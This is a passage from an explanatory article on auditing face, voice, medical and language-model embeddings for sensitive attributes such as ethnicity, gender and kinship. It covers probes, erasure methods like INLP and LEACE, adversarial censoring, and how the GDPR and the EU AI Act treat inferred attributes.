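A network learns from the new labels during fine-tuning, so only the difference between its performance and that of a network trained from scratch on the same data is evidence about what it had already learned. Song and Shmatikov made this comparison by fine-tuning their classifiers for new tasks on sets 2% to 10% as large as the original training sets. A network first trained to tell men from women was 7 to 15 percentage points better at identifying 500 people than one trained from scratch. For race, the advantage was 4.7 points with the smallest set and less than 3 points with the larger ones. A network trained on medical records to predict mortality risk had no consistent advantage at predicting age.

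Recording the effort needed to detect an attribute can also show an operator which safeguard would help. Suppose an audit finds an AUC of 0.70 for kinship from similarity scores alone, and 0.72 after training a probe on 5,000 labelled pairs of vectors. Keeping the vectors secret but publishing the scores would then do very little to hide kinship.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* calls a language model's capabilities latent if prompting or steering can bring them out. Zero-shot tests and probes check for roughly this kind of capability. Fine-tuning shows how much training it would take to add a capability the model lacks.

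### Why an audit can only bound absence

One successful test on new people, with confounds excluded, is enough to show that a capability exists, but an auditor would have to rule out every possible probe to show that it does not.

Öztürk and colleagues express this asymmetry as an inequality. Let C be the attribute, R the embedding, and I(C;R) the amount of information that R contains about C. For any probe,

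I(C;R) ≥ H(C) − (the probe's average log loss on new people)

H(C) is the uncertainty about the attribute before anyone sees the embedding. For an attribute that half of people have, this is 1 bit. Log loss measures how much uncertainty remains after the probe's prediction, plus a penalty for misplaced confidence. If it averages 0.8 bits, the embedding must contain at least 0.2 bits of information about the attribute. If the probe always predicts 50%, its log loss is 1 bit and the bound is zero. A bound of zero is true of every embedding, even one from which a better probe could predict the attribute perfectly.

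Auditors should report a negative finding with the probes used, the number of training labels, the people tested and the smallest AUC the test could have detected. The finding may still become outdated if someone develops a better probe or collects more labels, possibly after the embeddings have been shared.

### What a finding is worth to a misuser

AUC does not depend on how common an attribute is, so it is useful for comparing attributes, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out. For the same reason, AUC alone cannot show how often a misuser would be right about an individual.

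If a share π of people have the attribute, and the misuser's threshold flags a share t of them and a share f of everyone else, the share of flagged people who really have it is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.80, and its scores are normally distributed with equal spread among people with and without the attribute. If the misuser accepts flagging 5% of the people who don't have the attribute, the probe flags about 32% of those who do.

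| Share of people with the attribute | People flagged out of 10,000 | Share of flagged people who have it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 1,049 | 62% |
| 1 in 100 | 527 | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 503 | 0.6% |

The same probe is informative about a common trait but nearly useless for diagnosing a rare disease in a particular person. Misuse can cause harm even when the hit rate is low. For example, an insurer could charge all 503 people in the last row more, although 500 of them do not have the disease.

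Someone who wants to misuse an embedding model also needs labels. These are easy to collect for family ties, which Mishra and Kinnunen took from Wikipedia and IMDb, and for any condition whose patients appear in medical journals. An audit should therefore report how well a probe performs with different numbers of labelled people, such as 50, 500 and 5,000. Labels collected for one face encoder may also work for another, because a linear conversion between the encoders can allow a probe trained on one to be used on the other.

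### Testing reliance by erasing the attribute

None of these tests shows whether the encoder uses the attribute for its original task. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests this by removing the attribute from a model's internal vectors and measuring how much worse the model becomes at that task.

They removed attributes by iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method introduced in *Null It Out* (2020). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, scales its weights w to length 1, and subtracts that direction from every vector x:

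x → x − (w·x)w

The attribute usually remains partly predictable from other directions. INLP therefore trains a new classifier on what is left and repeats the process until no linear classifier does better than always giving the most common answer.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT, whose original task is predicting words. Removing any part of a vector can do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions as a control. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

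| Property erased | Probe's accuracy before erasure | Word prediction, property erased | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (subject, object, etc.) | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
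| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, but erasing that information did not harm BERT's word prediction. BERT may use the information only in earlier layers, which this experiment did not alter. Across the six properties tested, the probe's accuracy was essentially uncorrelated with how much erasing the property affected word prediction.

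The first row is hard to interpret because INLP removed 738 directions from 768-dimensional vectors. That left little to predict words with, and removing random directions did almost as much damage.

A method from *LEACE* (2023) changes the vectors far less. It relies on a theorem that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant answer if and only if every group has the same average vector. The proof uses the fact that the usual losses are convex, so a linear classifier's average loss on a group is at least its loss at the group's average vector. If the groups share the same average, the classifier's output there is the same for every group, and a constant answer would do as well.

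To make the averages equal for a yes-or-no attribute, LEACE applies

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where μ is the overall average, δ is the difference between the two groups' averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix. Suppose vectors have two uncorrelated numbers, women average (1, 0) and men average (−1, 0), in equal numbers. Then δ is (2, 0), and a woman at (1.4, 0.3) moves to (0, 0.3). Everyone's first number becomes zero and the second stays the same. When the numbers are correlated, the formula takes this into account so that the total squared change is as small as possible.

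*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments. Erasing grammatical relations with INLP lowered word prediction accuracy to 8.7%, but removing the same number of random directions lowered it further, to 4.7%. With LEACE, accuracy was 86.8% after the erasure and 93.7% after the random control. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but much less than the original figures suggested. Giving the correct labels back to the model as extra input raised accuracy to 96.6% after LEACE but only 87.1% after INLP, which suggests that INLP had removed other useful information too.

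The same design would work for a face encoder, with recognition accuracy as the measure. An auditor could erase ancestry from the embeddings, confirm that even a strong probe can no longer predict it, and compare the resulting error rates with those from removing random directions instead. If false matches rose mainly between people of different ancestry, the encoder had been using ancestry, or something correlated with it, to tell them apart.

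### What linear erasure leaves behind

LEACE makes group averages equal, but two groups with the same average can still be easy to distinguish. If half the women score −1 on some direction, the other half score +1, and all the men score 0, both averages are 0. A linear classifier can't separate the two groups, but a rule that checks the distance from zero classifies everyone correctly.

Öztürk and colleagues trained probes to predict gender from ArcFace face embeddings. Applying LEACE to erase gender lowered a linear probe's balanced accuracy from 65.1% to 48.0%, about chance, but a neural network scored 95.8% before the erasure and 96.0% after it.

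A zero-shot test could also miss the remaining information. The average dot product between two people chosen independently depends only on their groups' average vectors. Once those averages are equal, two people of the same gender should on average be no more similar than two people of different genders, provided that the vectors' lengths don't vary much. An auditor who checked only similarity scores and a linear probe could therefore conclude that gender was gone, even though a small network could still predict it almost perfectly.

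Erasing kinship in this way is probably impossible. Each family is a separate group, and making the averages of k families equal can remove up to k − 1 dimensions. With 600 families and 512-dimensional embeddings, this would normally remove every dimension. With fewer families, some dimensions would remain, but the guarantee would not cover families outside the data.

### When the attribute is tied to the task

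Erasure can also fail because the attribute is correlated with the embedding's intended task. He et al. studied this with 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The permitted task was detecting a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

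Suppose a score for collapsed lung averages 1 when the condition is present and 0 when it is absent, whether or not there is a tube. Images with a tube then average 0.88 and images without one average 0.11. LEACE requires these averages to be equal. The simplest way to meet this requirement and still detect collapsed lungs is to score images with a tube 0.77 lower than images without one that have the same diagnosis. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can then use the score to help work out who had a tube. More generally, He and colleagues prove that if the task and the attribute are associated, global linear erasure must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave a linear signal for the attribute among people with the same task label.

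In their experiment, the erased embeddings passed two common audits. A linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as it must. The strongest attack on new images had an AUC of 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. But when they gave the attacker the diagnosis and compared only patients who shared it, the AUC was 0.771, down from 0.870 before the erasure, so much of the leak remained. The erasure also lowered the AUC of a linear detector for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731.

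He and colleagues propose equalizing the averages within each diagnosis. The detector's AUC then recovered to 0.865, while the leak stayed about the same, at 0.767. They recommend that auditors always test within groups that share the task label. The estimate for patients without a collapsed lung is less certain, because only about 34 images in each test set showed a tube but no collapsed lung.

This remedy would not help with a permanent attribute, such as ancestry, in an identity embedding. The task label is the person, and a person's ancestry is the same in all of their photographs, so there is no difference within a label for the method to erase. It could only remove things that vary between photographs of the same person, such as smiles and hats.

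### Training against the attribute

Another approach, called censoring or adversarial training, trains the encoder against a classifier trained to recover the attribute. The encoder has to do well at its own task while making the classifier fail.

Song and Shmatikov's results suggest that how much task accuracy is lost by censoring an attribute depends on how much the task and the attribute have in common. In their gender classifier, censoring lowered the accuracy of inferring race from 62.18% to 53.28%, removing a little under half of the probe's advantage over guessing. Gender accuracy barely changed, from 90.38% to 90.15%. In the network that identified people, however, hiding which faces came from the same photograph cut identification accuracy from 77.34% to 52.02%. When they gave more weight to censoring race, the accuracy of inferring it went up.

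Tests of other behavioural signals also gave mixed results. *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* applied four removal methods to already trained embeddings. For voices, the best method lowered gender-prediction accuracy from 86.1% to 52.1%, while the equal error rate rose only from 0.90% to 0.97%. For embeddings of typing behaviour on phones, the same method lowered one model's gender accuracy from 62.0% to 50.0% with little loss of performance, but raised another's from 62.7% to 65.2%. Another method made a third model nearly useless, raising its equal error rate from 12.2% to 44.7%. The paper attributes such differences more to how each model arranges the information than to how much was present at the start.

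The accuracy of the classifier used during training is a poor measure of whether an attribute has been removed, because the encoder was trained to make that particular classifier fail. In one variant that Öztürk and colleagues tested, this classifier predicted gender with at most 51.8% accuracy, but a new network trained afterwards on the same embeddings reached at least 62.2%.

Song and Shmatikov, *FaceLinkGen* (2026) and *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (2025) all found that vectors treated to protect privacy still leaked attributes. The exception, in the last paper, was encryption that lets a computer compare two vectors without decrypting them. The encryption protects against a thief who lacks the key, but an operator who holds it could still run a probe.

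### Whether partial removal is enough

Öztürk and colleagues give a short proof that perfect recognition is incompatible with perfect removal of a permanent attribute, because a template that identifies a person perfectly also determines their permanent attributes. In principle, removal need not reduce accuracy much. Suppose an encoder never confuses a man with a woman. If its embeddings lost all trace of gender but were otherwise as good, men and women would be confused with each other as often as people of the same gender are, and the overall false match rate at a given threshold would roughly double. That is equivalent to losing 1 bit of information, while singling out one person in a million takes about 20 bits.

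Existing methods lose more recognition accuracy. In *Multi-IVE*, Melzi, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues tried to hide sex, age and ethnicity together by removing the parts of an embedding most useful for predicting them. On ArcFace's original coordinates, this worked no better than removing coordinates at random, apparently because the information is spread throughout the vector. It worked better after principal component analysis, but with 300 of the 512 components removed, a probe still predicted sex with 82% accuracy, age group with 61% and ethnic group with 72%. Removing nearly all the components lowered the average of the three to 42.8%, close to the 39% expected from guessing, but raised the equal error rate for recognition to 34.5%. Protecting the first five components from removal limited that error rate to 13.6%, with an average probe accuracy of 48.7%.

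Melzi and colleagues reply that operators can remove only as much as their application can tolerate. TEMPER, a method by Öztürk and colleagues, offers some support for this. It compresses the embedding into fewer numbers, starting from its main principal components. Training then makes a gender classifier as uncertain as possible while keeping the similarity between photographs of the same person close to its original value. The table shows the share of same-person pairs that the system accepts at a threshold that accepts one in 1,000 different-person pairs. Without removal, the share is 97.6%, and a probe predicts gender with 96.0% accuracy.

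| Limit on the probe's gender accuracy | TEMPER | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| 60% | 94.2% | 87.9% |
| 55% | 92.1% | 87.9% |
| 52.5% | 82.4% | 76.7% |

TEMPER loses 5.5 points of recognition when it reduces gender accuracy from 96% to 55%, and almost 10 more when it goes down to 52.5%. Stopping at 55% may be sensible for an operator who mainly wants to prevent mass profiling, because a gender guess that is right 55% of the time provides very little information about any one person.

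Keeping fewer components, without using any gender labels, is also surprisingly effective. With 42 components, the system still accepted 92.0% of same-person pairs, and gender accuracy fell to 70.7%. Multi-IVE, which used labels to help choose the 128 components it kept, did worse on both measures, at 90.2% and 75.2%. A removal method should therefore outperform plain compression before we credit its results to targeting the attribute.

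All of these figures depend on the probes used to obtain them. For ethnicity, TEMPER brought the accuracy of probes trained on a separate photograph collection close to 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four groups. When Öztürk and colleagues instead trained the probes on photographs from the test collection, using different people from those in the test, accuracy did not stay near chance under any of the ethnicity settings they tried. Under one setting, it rose from 36.2% to 53.4%.

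### What the law regulates

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of data. These include data that reveal ethnic origin, data about health or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. Article 9 prohibits processing them unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. An operator that stores face embeddings therefore needs an exception for recognition alone. If an audit shows that the embeddings also reveal other attributes, people who agreed to recognition may not have agreed to that.

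The main precedent on inferred attributes is *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (Case C-184/20), a 2022 judgment of the EU's highest court, the CJEU. A Lithuanian law required an ethics commission to publish officials' private interests online to prevent corruption. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2022), one official objected because the published information included his spouse's name, from which readers could infer his sexual orientation. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* summarises the ruling as holding that data liable to reveal sensitive information indirectly also belong to the special categories.

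One argument against this reading was that the GDPR refers to data "revealing" ethnic origin but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" might imply a more direct link. The law firm Wiggin explains that the court rejected this distinction because it would protect some kinds of sensitive data less than others.

By the same logic, an embedding from which a probe can infer ethnicity could count as data revealing ethnic origin, even if the operator never runs the probe. How far this extends is uncertain, because the court did not have to decide how accurate an inference must be. A spouse's name usually reveals a person's sexual orientation, whereas a probe with an AUC of 0.62 barely changes the odds that a person has a particular ethnicity.

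The EU's AI Act bans certain inferences outright. Article 5(1)(g), as reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, prohibits selling or using systems that categorise individuals from their biometric data to infer their race, politics, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation or sex life. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the Act as prohibiting practices that legislators consider incompatible with fundamental rights. According to myctrl.tools' *Biometric Categorization Prohibited*, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, carries a maximum penalty of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and exempts lawful labelling or filtering of biometric data.

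The list in Article 5(1)(g) omits health, kinship, age and gender. A system that inferred a genetic syndrome from a portrait would fall outside this ban, although the GDPR's rules on health data would still apply. The ban covers inferring a listed attribute but not storing embeddings from which it could be inferred.

Song and Shmatikov anticipated part of this problem in 2019. The GDPR requires organisations to disclose why they collect data and to obtain consent for those purposes. Song and Shmatikov argue that organisations cannot disclose everything a trained model has learned, or ask for consent to it, because nobody can list it all. Deleting the training data does not help, because the model can still be adapted to a new purpose. They conclude that regulators should focus on how people apply models and accept that the models may recognise sensitive attributes. The AI Act's ban on inferring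 race from biometric data is one such restriction on use.

Their argument is strong against rules that assume a complete list of what a model can detect, but purpose limits also restrict what an organisation may do with an embedding once it has one. Such limits are hard to enforce because an inference leaves few traces. Someone with stolen embeddings can run a probe in private, and a regulator is unlikely to find out. For attackers whom linear erasure cannot stop, He and colleagues recommend erasure designed for nonlinear probes, or access restrictions and contracts that limit what recipients may do with the data. Access restrictions reduce the number of people who could probe the embeddings, including for attributes that no audit has found.
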